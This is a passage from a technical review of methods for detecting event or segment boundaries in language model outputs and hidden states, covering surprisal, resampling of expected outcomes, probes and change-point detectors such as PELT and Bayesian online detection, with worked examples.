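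Here $\mu$ and $\sigma$ are the mean and standard deviation of surprisal over a window of recent tokens, and $\gamma$ is a user-set multiplier. With a mean of 2.0 nats, a standard deviation of 1.5 nats and a multiplier of 1, the threshold is 3.5 nats. A token of probability 0.02 has a surprisal of 3.91 nats and becomes a candidate boundary, while a token of probability 0.05 has a surprisal of 3.00 nats and does not. In a harder passage with a mean of 3.0 nats and the same standard deviation and multiplier, the threshold would be 4.5 nats, and neither token would cross it.

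Because the threshold is relative, the rule finds candidates in almost any text. If surprisal followed a normal distribution, 16 per cent of tokens would lie more than one standard deviation above the mean, so about one token in six would be a candidate even if the subject never changed. In one comparison, Fountas and colleagues set the multiplier $\gamma$ to 0.001, which meant that practically every token with above-average surprisal qualified. The number of segments therefore depends mostly on $\gamma$ and is not evidence of how many natural parts a text has.

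EM-LLM then adjusts the boundaries using the model's internal representations. It computes the similarity $A_{ij}$ between the attention keys of every pair of tokens in the local context, and moves each boundary to the position that gives the best score for internal cohesion. One such score is modularity:

$$f = \frac{1}{4m} \sum_{i,j} \Big[A_{ij} - \frac{k_i k_j}{2m}\Big]\,\delta(c_i, c_j)$$

Here, $k_i$ is token $i$'s total similarity to all other tokens, $m$ is the total similarity in the matrix, and $\delta(c_i,c_j)$ is 1 when both tokens belong to the same segment and 0 otherwise. The score is high when tokens in a segment resemble one another more than expected from their overall similarity. The alternative score, conductance, measures the similarity between tokens on opposite sides of a boundary, so lower is better.

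In the honeybee text, "winter" might cross the surprise threshold while "In" does not. If the key of "In" resembles the keys of the winter sentence, the adjustment moves the boundary back one token to "In", so the final boundary need not fall on a surprising token. The algorithm searches only between the previous boundary and the current one, so it can move a boundary earlier but not later.

Fountas and colleagues measured the cohesion of the resulting segments on a collection of English books. The values below are modularity, multiplied by 100,000, relative to randomly placed boundaries.

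| Method | Mistral-7B | Llama-2-7B | Llama-3-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed length | −2.3 | −1.1 | −1.6 |
| Fixed length, adjusted | 29.2 | 13.4 | 18.9 |
| Surprisal | 18.6 | 8.7 | 13.1 |
| Surprisal, adjusted | 39.9 | 18.7 | 27.0 |

Surprisal clearly beats fixed lengths, but adjusting fixed-length segments improves modularity more than surprisal alone does. This comparison favours the adjustment because it optimises the score reported in the table. On conductance, surprisal alone did better than adjusted fixed-length segments in all three models. The standard deviations are also large, and the figure of 27.0 has a standard deviation of 35.6.

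The practical gains were mostly small. The best version of EM-LLM raised the average score on LongBench, a set of long-text tasks, by 0.2 to 1.8 points across five base models, compared with InfLLM, an earlier system that cuts text into fixed-length blocks. The largest gains were in finding a particular passage, where the score with Mistral-7B rose from 64 to about 85.

With Llama-3.1-8B, EM-LLM scored 51.6 on average, compared with 39.3 when the model processed the full text. This lead comes entirely from four of the fifteen tasks: question classification, dialogue summaries and two kinds of code completion. The full-text model scored below 20 on these four, which may reflect a problem with the format of its answers more than difficulty with long texts. On the other eleven tasks, the full-text model was about one point better on average.

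Fountas and colleagues compared the methods' boundaries with event boundaries that listeners had marked in three podcasts. The surprisal boundaries were closest to the human ones by Wasserstein distance, which measures how far one set of positions has to move to match another. But they report that ordinary correlations and distances differed very little between the methods, so the evidence that the boundaries match human events is weak.

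In these experiments, the model read existing texts. The rule would behave differently during generation, when very improbable tokens are rare. Greedy decoding always takes the most probable token, so it would produce a token of probability 0.02 only if every alternative were even less likely. The moving threshold would adapt to the lower average surprise, but the remaining peaks would often mark places with many acceptable continuations, such as the start of a sentence or a choice between synonyms.

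### The probability of a boundary marker

A model can also estimate directly whether a boundary belongs at a given position. Staub and colleagues, whose drift signal appeared in the previous section, instructed Llama-3.3-70B to copy a story and insert a paragraph sign only at event boundaries. At every word, they recorded the log probability that the sign would come next, and called this signal "shift". The model did not need to write the sign for them to measure it.

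Staub and colleagues compared how well shift and drift predicted brain activity in one 28-year-old man, who spent more than seven hours in a scanner listening to thirteen German crime stories. For each story, they predicted his brain activity from the signals using a model fitted to the other twelve. Shift predicted activity in several auditory and speech areas in all thirteen stories. Drift was much less consistent. It did best in the left angular gyrus, a region associated with combining meaning over longer stretches, where it was a significant predictor in six stories. The two signals are correlated, but each still contributed separately when the model included both.

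Events usually end at the end of a sentence, so the shift signal might have mostly reflected punctuation. When Staub and colleagues added punctuation marks as a competing predictor, shift kept its large effects in the auditory and speech areas, and punctuation had much smaller ones. But they did not model pauses or pitch directly, and the auditory cortex responds strongly to both, so some of the effect of shift may come from how the narrator read the stories.

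A separate test avoids the problem of sound by using a written story of 1,256 words, which Staub and colleagues had generated with GPT-4. Nine people marked its event boundaries. A randomly chosen boundary word received a higher shift score than a randomly chosen other word 94.5 per cent of the time, compared with 78.1 per cent for punctuation alone. The figure was 92.9 per cent among words without punctuation and 85.8 per cent among words with it, so the score reflects more than punctuation.

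It would still produce many false alarms as a detector, because only 49 of the words were boundaries. Averaged over the possible thresholds, about 43 per cent of the words it flagged were boundaries. The story was also an easy case, because the instructions to GPT-4 specified clearly separated events.

The marker's probability was typically about 0.07 per cent at words with punctuation and about 0.0002 per cent elsewhere, so the signal consists of differences between very small numbers. The signal also depends on the instruction, because a model told to look for event boundaries may compute something at the end of an event that it would not compute if it were reading or writing the story without that instruction. A peak in shift is therefore good evidence that the model can recognise an event boundary, but much weaker evidence that its ordinary processing changes there.

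### Following the expected answer

When a text leads to a definite result, you can track the probability of each possible result. Antony, Hartshorne and colleagues did this for basketball games in *Behavioral, Physiological, and Neural Signatures of Surprise during Naturalistic Sports Viewing*. They measured surprise as the change in a team's probability of winning, and found that changes that went against viewers' current expectations predicted where people perceived a new event.

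For a language model, resampling gives similar probabilities. One stops the text at some token, lets the model complete it many times and counts the results. *The Language Model Understood the Prompt was Ambiguous* (2021) used this method on sentences with a temporary ambiguity. It used the share of completions that fitted each grammatical reading to estimate the probability a model gave that reading, and found that the models often maintained several readings at once.

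In *Forking Paths in Neural Text Generation*, Bigelow, Holtzman and colleagues (2024) resampled at every token of an answer to find "forking tokens", single tokens whose replacement by a likely alternative would lead to a very different outcome. GPT-3.5, an OpenAI model now several generations old, first wrote one answer greedily. At each position, the researchers then took up to ten tokens with a probability of at least 5 per cent, including the one in the original answer, and generated 30 completions from each. A second model, Gemini Flash, extracted the final answer from every completion.

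If $o_{t,w}$ is the distribution of final answers when token $w$ stands at position $t$, the expected outcome just before the model chooses that token is

$$o_t = \sum_w p(w \mid x_{<t})\; o_{t,w}$$

The distribution $o_t$ gives a probability for each possible answer. To look for change points, Bigelow and colleagues reduced it to a single number, its distance from the distribution at the first token, $y_t = \|o_t - o_0\|$. They then fitted a Bayesian change-point model, which divides the series of distances into straight-line segments and estimates the probability of a break at each token.

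Measuring only the distance from the starting probabilities misses some changes. If three answers start out equally likely and the model becomes certain of the first, the distance is 0.82. If it then switches completely to the second answer, the distance is still 0.82, so the series shows no break. The software also rescales each series, which made slight fluctuations in a nearly flat one look like change points. Bigelow and colleagues added a little noise to suppress these false change points.

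The analysis covered 30 questions from each of seven tasks. The second column gives the share of answers with at least one change point. Survival is the estimated chance that the model generates the whole answer without sampling a token that shifts the outcome by more than 0.6. With two possible answers, a shift of 0.6 is a change of 42 percentage points.

| Task | With a change point | Mean survival |
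|---|---|---|
| Following coin flips | 0% | 0.20 |
| Joining the last letters of names | 63% | 0.30 |
| Algebra word problems (AQuA) | 30% | 0.33 |
| School mathematics (GSM8k) | 27% | 0.18 |
| Exam questions (MMLU) | 43% | 0.13 |
| Questions that need several facts (HotpotQA) | 32% | 0.26 |
| Stories with a choice of two endings | 7% | 0.27 |

The change points have different causes. In the letter task, many fell at the final answer because the outcome was uncertain until the model wrote the letters. One HotpotQA question first required the name of an American actress born on a certain date. The correct final answer, Robin Tunney, remained the most likely until token 34, where the model wrote the wrong name, Mia Sara. From then on, it was almost certain to end with that name. In a GSM8k problem about electricity, an opening bracket after "weekly consumption" led most often to $3,528, while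 the word "by" led to $504.

Survival concerns the tokens that the model could have chosen but did not, and Bigelow and colleagues found almost no correlation between it and the number of change points. Survival can be low even if no single token carries a high risk, since a risk of 1.6 per cent at each of 100 tokens brings it down to 0.20. The survival figure for coin flips is puzzling, though, because most of GPT-3.5's answers to these questions were nearly certain from the beginning, so alternative tokens should rarely have changed them. The estimate of survival, the estimate of certainty, or both are probably off.

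Analysing each answer took about a million tokens, which cost roughly $2 at the time, and the whole study cost around $500. Using 10 to 20 completions per token instead of 30 hardly changed the number of change points, so the study could have cost about half as much. Even at half the cost, resampling is far too expensive for routine monitoring of long answers.

### Why surprise and outcome come apart

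An improbable token changes the expected outcome only if it leads to a different outcome than its alternatives would. "Scent" and "odour" may have very different probabilities in the first honeybee paragraph, but the second paragraph will be about winter whichever word the model chooses. Conversely, a token with a probability of one half is not very surprising, but the model may reach one answer after it and another after the alternatives.

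There is a limit to how much an expected token can do. Let $p$ be the token's probability, $a$ the probability of some answer after it, and $b$ the average probability of that answer after the other tokens. Before the choice, the answer's probability is $pa + (1-p)b$. Writing the token changes it by

$$a - \big[pa + (1-p)b\big] = (1-p)(a-b)$$

Since $a - b$ lies between −1 and 1, the change can't exceed $1-p$. The following cases apply this formula to the probability of a paragraph about winter.

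| Token's probability | Surprisal (nats) | Winter before | Winter after | Largest possible change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | 3.91 | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.98 |
| 0.50 | 0.69 | 0.60 | 0.95 | 0.50 |
| 0.98 | 0.02 | 0.60 | 0.61 | 0.02 |

The threshold in the EM-LLM example would catch the token in the first row and miss the one in the second, the only one that matters for the topic. A nearly certain token cannot cause a large jump by itself. A token with a probability of 0.95 can multiply an answer's probability by at most 1/0.95. Over twenty such tokens, the answer's probability could still climb to 1 from as low as about 0.36, but the small steps would appear as drift and not as a change point.

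One of the MMLU examples, a physics problem, corresponds to the second row. The expected answer settled when GPT-3.5 wrote the first digit of 9.8. The 9 had a probability of 54 per cent, so its surprisal was only 0.62 nats. The digit 8, which would have begun a different answer, had a probability of 29 per cent.

Across their data, Bigelow and colleagues found hardly any correlation between a token's probability and the probability of a change point there. The strongest change points tended to be at high-probability tokens, which goes against the idea that forks are unlikely tokens. Some of this may come from the estimates, which leave out tokens with a probability below 5 per cent and weight the completions by their probability, so the limit of $1-p$ need not hold exactly. The test also used greedy answers, which seldom contain very improbable tokens. It is good evidence that likely tokens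 can be forks, but it doesn't measure how often a rare token changes the outcome when a model samples more freely.

Similarly, the hidden state's trajectory can change direction at words with low surprisal. Barenholtz found that connectives such as "and", "as" and "that" were especially common among these words. Connectives are easy to predict, but they open a new part of the sentence, and Barenholtz suggests that the trajectory in the new part differs in kind from the one before.

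### Reading the expected outcome from hidden states

If the hidden state contains the expected outcome, a probe could replace most of the resampling. In *Are language models aware of the road not taken?*, Zur, Geiger and colleagues (2025) used Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, a small open model, because GPT-3.5's hidden states are not public. They resampled its answers to ten AQuA problems and trained linear probes to predict the distribution of final answers at each token from that token's hidden state.

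The answer could be predictable from the text alone, so they trained a second set of probes on the hidden states of Gemma-2-2B as it processed the same text. At layer 8, the average divergence between the predicted and the resampled distribution was 0.11 for Llama's own states and 0.19 for Gemma's. Always choosing the most common answer gave a divergence of 0.85. Another model could therefore extract most of the information the probes needed from the text, but Llama's states seem to contain some additional information about its likely answer. Gemma is also the smaller model, which could explain part of the gap.

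Zur and colleagues also tested whether they could push the model towards a chosen answer, and at which tokens. For each answer, they averaged the hidden states of 500 generations that ended in it, did the same for 500 that did not, and used the difference as a steering vector. They added this vector to the hidden states from a given token onwards, generated ten continuations, and measured how much more often the chosen answer appeared than without steering.

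In their main example, selling a book for 27.50 gives a profit of 10 per cent, and the model has to work out the percentage profit or loss at a price of 25.75. The correct answer is a profit of 3 per cent. At token 114 the model wrote "loss", and the expected outcome shifted abruptly to a loss of 3 per cent. Steering towards the correct answer worked fairly well before that token and hardly at all after it. Across the tokens of this answer, steering success correlated with the original probability of the correct answer (0.57), and the average correlation over four examples was 0.64.

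Zur and colleagues take this to mean that a model is easiest to steer while it is still uncertain. The pattern is consistent with this, but the correlation uses the probability of one answer rather than a measure of uncertainty. An answer with a probability of 0.95 leaves little uncertainty, but it also leaves at most 0.05 for steering to add. The correlation also treats neighbouring tokens as separate observations, although both curves change mainly at a few places. The four questions were ones on which the model gave its most common answer in only four to six of ten attempts.

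The word "loss" may explain the drop just as well as a change in the hidden state would. Once the word is in the text, every later token can attend to it, and the steering vector has to counteract what the model has already written. Separating the two explanations would require steering the model just before it writes a decisive word that it is already almost certain to choose. If steering also failed there, the commitment would have come before the word.

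Zur and colleagues tested the probes on held-out tokens, but the expected outcome is often nearly the same for many tokens in a row, so a probe can score well by identifying which part of an answer a token comes from. To replace resampling in practice, a probe would also have to work on questions it was not trained on.

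## Turning a signal into boundaries

Surprisal and the distance between states have a value at every token, so an algorithm called a detector is needed to pick out the values that mark a boundary. *Selective review of offline change point detection methods* (Truong, Oudre and Vayatis, 2018) distinguishes offline detectors, which work on a complete series, from online ones, which aim to report a change as soon as it occurs. Either kind works on a finished answer, but a monitor that has to react while the model is still writing needs an online detector. Every detector also has a setting, such as a threshold or a penalty, that largely determines how many boundaries it reports.

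### Thresholds and local minima

The simplest detector takes the similarity between neighbouring states and puts a boundary wherever it falls below a threshold (or, equivalently, wherever the distance rises above one). It needs only the current state and the one before it, so it can run during generation. Suppose that one coordinate of the hidden state has these values at ten successive tokens:

> 0.1, 0.2, 0.0, 0.1, 0.2, 1.1, 0.9, 1.0, 1.2, 0.8

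The distances between neighbouring values are 0.1, 0.2, 0.1, 0.1, 0.9, 0.2, 0.1, 0.2 and 0.4. A threshold of 0.5 gives one boundary, after the fifth value. Lowering it to 0.3 adds a boundary before the last value, and lowering it to 0.15 gives five boundaries in total.

A team at AI Safety Camp tried a threshold of this kind on Mistral 7B, a small open model. It computed the cosine similarity between the states of tokens at a chosen layer and began a new chunk where the similarity fell below the threshold, updating the chunks as tokens arrived. The chunks seemed meaningful to the team, but the team looked at few texts (a companion analysis of attention patterns covered about two) and did not score the chunks against independently marked boundaries. The chosen threshold also determined how coarse the chunks were, as with the surprisal threshold in EM-LLM.

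In a related experiment, the same team trained probes to recognise the genre of a chunk, such as a story, a list or code, from its average hidden state. The probes did worse on a copy of Mistral with random weights, but the gap was surprisingly small. A network with random weights has learned nothing about language, so its states mostly reflect which tokens are present. Running the chunking algorithm on the random-weight copy would have been a useful control, showing how many of the algorithm's boundaries came from vocabulary alone.

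TextTiling, which Hearst published in 1994 for dividing articles by subject, looks for dips in similarity rather than low values. It compares the words in two adjacent blocks of text, moves both blocks along and records the similarity at each position. A local minimum becomes a boundary if the dip is deep enough. The depth is the sum of the rises from the minimum to the nearest peak on each side.

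Averages of hidden states can replace word counts. In the earlier bee example with windows of four tokens, the similarity falls from 1 to 0 at the change to winter and climbs back to 0.71 at the last position where both windows fit, which gives a depth of 1.71. Since the depth depends on nearby peaks, a slow decline in similarity over the whole text has little effect on it. During generation, though, the detector can't report a boundary until the similarity rises again. Versions that set the minimum depth from the average over the whole text can run only after generation ends.

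### Segments with constant means

Instead of looking at one position at a time, a detector can ask which division of the whole series fits best. Truong and colleagues describe most offline detectors as a combination of a cost for each segment, a search method and a constraint on the number of changes. With $K$ change points at $t_1 < \dots < t_K$, and with $t_0 = 0$ and $t_{K+1} = n$ for the two ends of the series, the detector minimises

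$$\sum_{k=0}^{K} c(y_{t_k+1}, \dots, y_{t_{k+1}}) + \beta K$$

The penalty $\beta$ is the price of each change point. Without it, the best solution would make every token its own segment. To find changes in the mean, one uses the squared distance of each value from the mean of its segment:

$$c(y_{a+1}, \dots, y_b) = \sum_{t=a+1}^{b} \|y_t - \bar y\|^2$$

For the ten values above, the overall mean is 0.56 and the squared error without a break is 2.064. A break after the fifth value gives segments with means of 0.12 and 1.00 and squared errors of 0.028 and 0.100, or 0.128 in total. Breaking one value earlier would leave an error of 0.653, and one value later 0.916. The break after the fifth value therefore saves 1.936, and the detector accepts it if the penalty is lower than that. Splitting off the last value as well saves another 0.05. The best solutions for different penalties are:

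| Penalty | Breaks after value | Squared error |
|---|---|---|
| Above 1.936 | none | 2.064 |
| 0.05 to 1.936 | 5 | 0.128 |
| 0.03 to 0.05 | 5 and 9 | 0.078 |
| 0.015 to 0.03 | 5, 8 and 9 | 0.048 |

The solution with one break is the best over a nearly fortyfold range of penalties, while the solutions with two and three breaks are each the best only over a narrow range. This is a good reason to trust the break in the one-break solution more than the others.

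A short formula explains these savings. If two neighbouring stretches have $n_1$ and $n_2$ values and means $\bar y_1$ and $\bar y_2$, a break between them reduces the squared error by

$$\frac{n_1 n_2}{n_1 + n_2}\,\|\bar y_1 - \bar y_2\|^2$$

In the example this is $2.5 \times 0.88^2 = 1.936$. If a shift lasts fifty tokens and follows fifty tokens at the old level, splitting there reduces the total squared error by 25 times the squared size of the shift. Splitting off one odd token at the end of a long segment reduces it by only about the square of that token's deviation. Under the same penalty, the fifty-token shift can therefore be detected at a fifth of the size that a single outlier would need.

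This is why a change-in-mean detector suits the states but not the distances between consecutive states. A lasting change moves the states to a new level, but the distances rise at one token and then return to their old level. In the ten-value example, the nine distances have a squared error of 0.542. The best single break reduces this error by only 0.123, but two breaks, one on either side of the 0.9, reduce it by 0.487. With a penalty below about 0.24, the detector returns a segment one token long with a boundary on each side. With a higher penalty, it finds no boundaries. A threshold or a search for peaks is better for detecting spikes in consecutive distances. A segment model suits a signal that stays at a new level after a change, such as the states or the expected outcome that Bigelow and colleagues tracked.

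### Searching all segmentations

Ten values allow 512 segmentations, and a thousand tokens allow about $10^{300}$, so no detector can try them one by one. Binary segmentation instead finds the best single break, accepts it if it reduces the squared error by more than the penalty, and repeats the search within each part. This is fast, but it can miss a short digression. For example, if ten values are all 0 except for two neighbouring 1s in the middle, the best single break reduces the error by 0.27, while the best two breaks together reduce it by 1.6. With a penalty of 0.5 per break, the two breaks should be accepted, but binary segmentation stops without accepting any.

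Dynamic programming finds the best solution exactly. Let $F(s)$ be the lowest total cost for the first $s$ values, and let $F(0) = -\beta$ so that the first segment is free. Whatever the best segmentation of these values is, it has a last change point at some position $t$ (or at 0, if there is no change), and the part before $t$ must itself have the best possible segmentation. Hence

$$F(s) = \min_{t < s}\big[F(t) + c(y_{t+1}, \dots, y_s) + \beta\big]$$

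The detector computes $F(1)$, $F(2)$ and so on, records the best $t$ at each step, then traces back through the recorded values to find the change points. Each step checks every earlier position, so the computation grows with the square of the sequence length.

Killick, Fearnhead and Eckley (2011), in *Optimal detection of changepoints with a linear computational cost*, made this faster without losing exactness. Their algorithm is PELT, short for pruned exact linear time. For squared error, it discards a position $t$ for good as soon as

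$$F(t) + c(y_{t+1}, \dots, y_s) \ge F(s)$$

because from then on, a last change at $s$ will always be at least as good as one at $t$. With a penalty of 0.5 in the worked series, $F(7)$ is 0.548, with the last change after the fifth value. For $t = 0$, which means no change so far, the left-hand side is $-0.5 + 1.154 = 0.654$. PELT therefore never considers a segment starting at the first value again.

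PELT's average running time grows in proportion to the length of the series, provided that the number of change points grows with it. In a long series without changes, PELT can discard very few candidate change points, so its running time may grow with the square of the length. In simulations by Killick and colleagues, binary segmentation was faster than PELT but substantially less accurate.

PELT goes through the series from left to right, so one could run it after every token, but boundaries it found earlier may then disappear. In the example, the best solution for the first six values has a break before the sixth, 1.1. If the seventh value had been 0.1 instead of 0.9, the best solution for all seven would have had no break. PELT's boundaries are therefore stable only once the text is finished.

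### Changes that leave the mean alone

States can also become more scattered without changing their average. In the series 0, 0, 0, 0, −1, 1, −1, 1, both halves have a mean of zero, so a break in the middle doesn't reduce the squared error at all. A kernel cost can find it. A kernel $k(x, y)$ is a measure of similarity between two states, and the cost of a segment with $n$ states is

$$c = \sum_{t} k(y_t, y_t) - \frac{1}{n} \sum_{s,t} k(y_s, y_t)$$

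where both sums run over the segment. With the Gaussian kernel $k(x,y) = e^{-\|x-y\|^2}$, the cost of the eight values falls from 3.51 to 1.96 when the detector breaks them in the middle. Truong and colleagues explain that such a kernel implicitly maps each state into another space, where any change in the distribution becomes a change in the mean.

With cosine similarity as the kernel, the cost is $n$ times one minus the average similarity within the segment. It is low when the segment forms a bright square in the similarity matrix, so the detector in effect looks for the best set of squares along the diagonal. This cost equals the squared error on states scaled to length 1, so it misses many changes that the Gaussian kernel can detect. PELT can minimise the cost with either kernel. *ruptures* (2018), a widely used Python library, provides kernel costs and an autoregressive cost, which detects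 changes in how each value depends on earlier ones.

In *Unsupervised Text Segmentation via Kernel Change-Point Detection on Sentence Embeddings*, Jia and Diaz-Rodriguez (2026) combined kernel costs with PELT to divide texts by topic. They represented each sentence by a vector from a separate encoder, so the results concern only the text. They also gave the same vectors to TextTiling, which allows a fair comparison of the detectors. The numbers below are the percentage of sentence pairs, a fixed distance apart, that a detector wrongly put in the same segment or in different ones. The last two columns use the MPNet encoder, and the kernel is cosine similarity.

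| Texts | TextTiling, words | TextTiling, vectors | Kernel cost, vectors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choi (artificial) | 46 | 31.7 | 5.7 |
| Joined abstracts | 47.9 | 27.1 | 9.1 |
| Wiki-300 | 60.3 | 38.1 | 33.2 |
| Wiki-50 | 47.6 | 38.9 | 40.5 |
| Chemical elements | 49.6 | 60.8 | 41.1 |

The kernel detector is far ahead on the first two collections, which consist of unrelated passages joined together. On Wikipedia articles its lead is small, and on one set TextTiling does slightly better. A generated answer usually stays on related subjects, so it probably resembles the articles more than the joined passages.

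### Detecting a change while the model writes

Adams and MacKay (2007), in *Bayesian Online Changepoint Detection*, keep track of the run length, the number of values since the last change. Their detector takes in one value at a time and returns a probability for every possible run length. The user supplies a model of the values within a segment and a hazard $H$, the prior probability of a change at each step. The detector first computes $\pi_t^{(r)}$, the probability of the new value given the last $r$ values. The run then either grows by one or ends:

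$$P(r_t = r+1,\, x_{1:t}) = P(r_{t-1} = r,\, x_{1:t-1})\;\pi_t^{(r)}\,(1-H)$$

$$P(r_t = 0,\, x_{1:t}) = \sum_r P(r_{t-1} = r,\, x_{1:t-1})\;\pi_t^{(r)}\,H$$

Dividing each of these terms by their sum turns them into probabilities. Because both lines contain the same $\pi_t^{(r)}$, the probability of run length 0 is exactly $H$ whatever the data, if the hazard is constant. Evidence for a new segment only appears once that segment contains a value, so an alarm has to be based on run lengths of 1 and above.

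Suppose that $H$ is 0.01, that values have a variance of 0.02 around their segment's mean, and that the means come from a normal distribution with mean 0.5 and standard deviation 0.5. At the sixth value of the worked series, the probability that a new segment has just begun jumps to over 99.9 per cent. At the tenth value, 0.8, it is only about 1 per cent, because 0.8 is a little low for its segment but a new segment would be no more likely to produce it.

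Turning these probabilities into boundaries requires an alarm rule. *Bagel* (2026) describes a faster Bayesian detector that raises an alarm when $-\log w_0 > c$, where $w_0$ is the probability that no change has occurred. With $c = 3$, the alarm is raised when the probability of a change exceeds 95 per cent. The detector then places the boundary at the most probable position, which may be several values back. The paper applied the detector to the number of tokens a commercial service generated per request, not to hidden states.

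Hidden states are difficult for Bayesian detection. Adams and MacKay assume that the values within a segment are independent draws from one distribution, but neighbouring states share much of their content. Treating a state's many coordinates as independent would also make the reported probabilities much too confident. If each of 5,120 coordinates favours a new segment by just 0.01 nats, the total is 51 nats, which is near certainty.

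*CHASM* (Khamesi, Cohen and colleagues, 2026) tested online detectors on something close to a hidden-state trajectory. The researchers fed Wikipedia articles to Qwen3-Embedding, a language model adapted to produce vectors for texts, took a vector at every token, and compared the detected changes with annotated ones. Their own detector continually refits a linear rule that predicts each vector from the one before, $x_t = \Theta x_{t-1} + \varepsilon_t$, and monitors the largest eigenvalues of the matrix $\Theta$. These describe how quickly the vectors decay and whether they rotate. A trajectory can start rotating without any change in its mean or variance, so detectors that track only those would miss it.

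Khamesi and colleagues scored the detectors by F1, which combines the share of reported boundaries that are correct with the share of true boundaries found. CHASM scored 0.50, a Bayesian online detector 0.16, and two other methods 0.49 and 0.48. The top three are indistinguishable, since scores varied by about 0.1 from article to article. Each score also came from the settings that worked best on the labelled data, and a new text would have no labels for choosing them. All detectors were disabled for the first 100 observations so that the estimates could settle. In a 300-token answer, they would miss any boundary in the first third.

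### A hidden Markov model from brain research

Neuroscientists face a similar problem when they record brain activity while a person watches a film. Baldassano and colleagues used a hidden Markov model, in which an unobserved state determines the distribution of each observation. They assumed that the viewer passes through $K$ events in a fixed order and that each event has a characteristic pattern of activity. At every time point, the viewer either stays in the current event or moves to the next.

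The algorithm starts with rough guesses and alternates between two steps. It first computes the probability of each event at each time point from the correlation between the current patterns and the recording. It then recomputes each pattern as an average of the recording, weighted by those probabilities. The noise level starts high and falls each round, which keeps the algorithm from settling too early on a poor solution. The algorithm outputs these probabilities, so uncertain boundaries appear as gradual transitions.

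The algorithm has to pass through all $K$ events and finish in the last one, so it needs the complete recording. It always returns $K$ events, even if the recording has none. To choose $K$, Baldassano and colleagues fitted the model to all viewers but one, then checked whether time points within an event in the remaining viewer's recording were more alike than equally distant time points on either side of a boundary. Language models have no direct equivalent of the remaining viewer, because a second pass over the same text gives practically the same states. One could test the boundaries on another model that reads the text, but this would favour boundaries that both models get from the words.

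The fixed order also means that a text returning to an earlier subject starts a new event instead of going back to the old one. Switching models allow such returns, so they are more natural for recurring modes of reasoning.

Geerligs, Gözükara and colleagues (2022), in *A partially nested cortical hierarchy of neural states underlies event segmentation*, instead used a greedy search, which adds boundaries step by step. They chose the number of states that made time points within a state most alike and those in neighbouring states least alike. They measured each boundary's strength as the correlation distance between the average patterns on its two sides. In 265 people watching a short Hitchcock film, strong boundaries coincided more often than weak ones with the event boundaries that other viewers had marked. Boundary strength would be easy to report for hidden states too, and it is more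 informative than a list of positions alone.

The detectors differ in what they require and in when they can run:

| Detector | The user sets | Output | During generation? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Similarity threshold | Threshold | Positions | Yes |
| Dips between windows | Window length, minimum depth | Positions and depths | With a delay |
| PELT, squared error or kernel | Penalty, cost | Best set of positions | No |
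| Bayesian online detection | Hazard, model of a segment, alarm level | Probability of each run length | Yes |
| Hidden Markov model | Number of events | Probability of each event at each point | No |

### Autocorrelation and the choice of penalty

Neighbouring hidden states tend to be alike, which statisticians call autocorrelation. This makes false alarms much more likely, because random highs and lows cancel out more slowly than they would in a series of independent values. A high value tends to have high neighbours, so whole stretches lie above or below the average and look like segments.

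Suppose that each deviation from the mean is 0.8 times the previous one plus fresh noise. The variance of the average over a long stretch is then about $(1+0.8)/(1-0.8) = 9$ times what it would be with independent values. A meaningless break also reduces the squared error by about nine times as much, so the penalty has to be about nine times as high to reject it.

Standard penalties don't allow for this autocorrelation. Killick and colleagues list two common ones for a cost equal to twice the negative log-likelihood. If a change point adds $p$ parameters to the model, Akaike's criterion sets $\beta = 2p$ and the Bayesian information criterion sets $\beta = p \log n$. For 1,000 states with 5,120 coordinates each, a new segment needs 5,120 new means, so the Bayesian penalty is about 35,000. If the states were independent noise with a variance of 1, a break at an arbitrary position would reduce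 the cost by 5,120 on average, and the penalty would easily outweigh that. With the autocorrelation above, the same break would reduce the cost by about 46,000, and the detector would place boundaries in a text where nothing had changed.

Jia and Diaz-Rodriguez worked out a sufficient penalty for dependent sentences. They assume that sentences more than $m$ positions apart are independent and that the kernel never exceeds $M$. Their guarantee requires

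$$\beta \ge 16M\sqrt{2(8m+5)\,T\log T} + 2M(1+6m)$$

for a text of $T$ sentences. The penalty grows with $m$, as it should. But for 1,000 independent sentences and $M = 1$ it is already about 4,200, while the total cost of the text can't exceed 1,000. A detector with this penalty would never report a boundary. In their benchmark tests, Jia and Diaz-Rodriguez used $C\sqrt{T \log T}$ with $C$ at 0.06 or 0.088, which comes to between 5 and 7 for a text of that length. They describe the theory as conservative, and it evidently can't justify the boundaries found in practice. In simulations with text from GPT-4.1, the results hardly depended on whether each sentence was written with the previous 10, 20 or 30 in view.

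They chose $C$ by an elbow method, which looks for the point where a higher penalty stops removing many boundaries. Finding the best segmentations for a range of penalties is more informative than using only one, and *Efficient penalty search for multiple changepoint problems* (2014) describes how to do this efficiently. Even a modest change in the penalty can greatly change the number of boundaries. In *Measuring Collective Semantic Change in Populations of Language Model Agents*, Kopteva (2026) applied PELT with a Gaussian-type kernel to two months of posts by AI agents on the platform Moltbook. On a measure of the posts' similarity, PELT found 12 change points at the chosen penalty, 22 when Kopteva divided the penalty by 1.7, and 5 when she multiplied it by 1.7. She treats the five as the strongest candidates but does not claim that they mark real transitions.

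A penalty also has to be judged against the scale of the data. *ChatGPT vs Teachers vs Students* (2026) tracked the monthly shares of 17 topics in online discussions about education. PELT found no break at penalties from 5 to 50, and the paper concluded that the topics had drifted gradually. But shares lie between 0 and 1. If each had a standard deviation of 3 percentage points, the total squared error across all topics over forty months would be about 0.6. A break can't reduce the error by more than that total, so unless the researchers had rescaled the shares, even a penalty of 5 was too high to detect any plausible change, abrupt or gradual. Two other methods did return breaks, but only because the researchers had fixed the number of breaks in advance.

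For monitoring models in use, *Sequential statistical inference for Large Language Models* (2026) suggests looking for changes in the distribution of each value given the past ones. One way is to predict each value from the previous one and look for changes in the errors. This removes much of the autocorrelation, but it also weakens lasting shifts. In the series with a coefficient of 0.8, a step of size 1 gives an error of 1 at the first token and only 0.2 at every later one. The detector then needs more tokens to distinguish the shift from noise.

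### Comparison with series that contain no change

A null test measures how often a detector would report equally strong boundaries in a series that has none. The easiest way to make such a series is to shuffle the original. In the worked example, the five low and five high values can be distributed over the ten positions in 252 ways. A single break saves as much as 1.936 in only two of them, when the low values all come first or all come last, so the chance of this happening at random is 0.8 per cent.

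Shuffling is nevertheless a poor test for change points, because it destroys every kind of order. The steadily rising series 0.1, 0.2, 0.3 and so on up to 1.0 has no abrupt change, but its best break also passes the shuffle test at 0.8 per cent. Kopteva used shuffled timestamps more suitably, to show that successive samples of posts had more similar vocabulary than samples in random order. This result supports dependence over time but does not show whether there were breaks.

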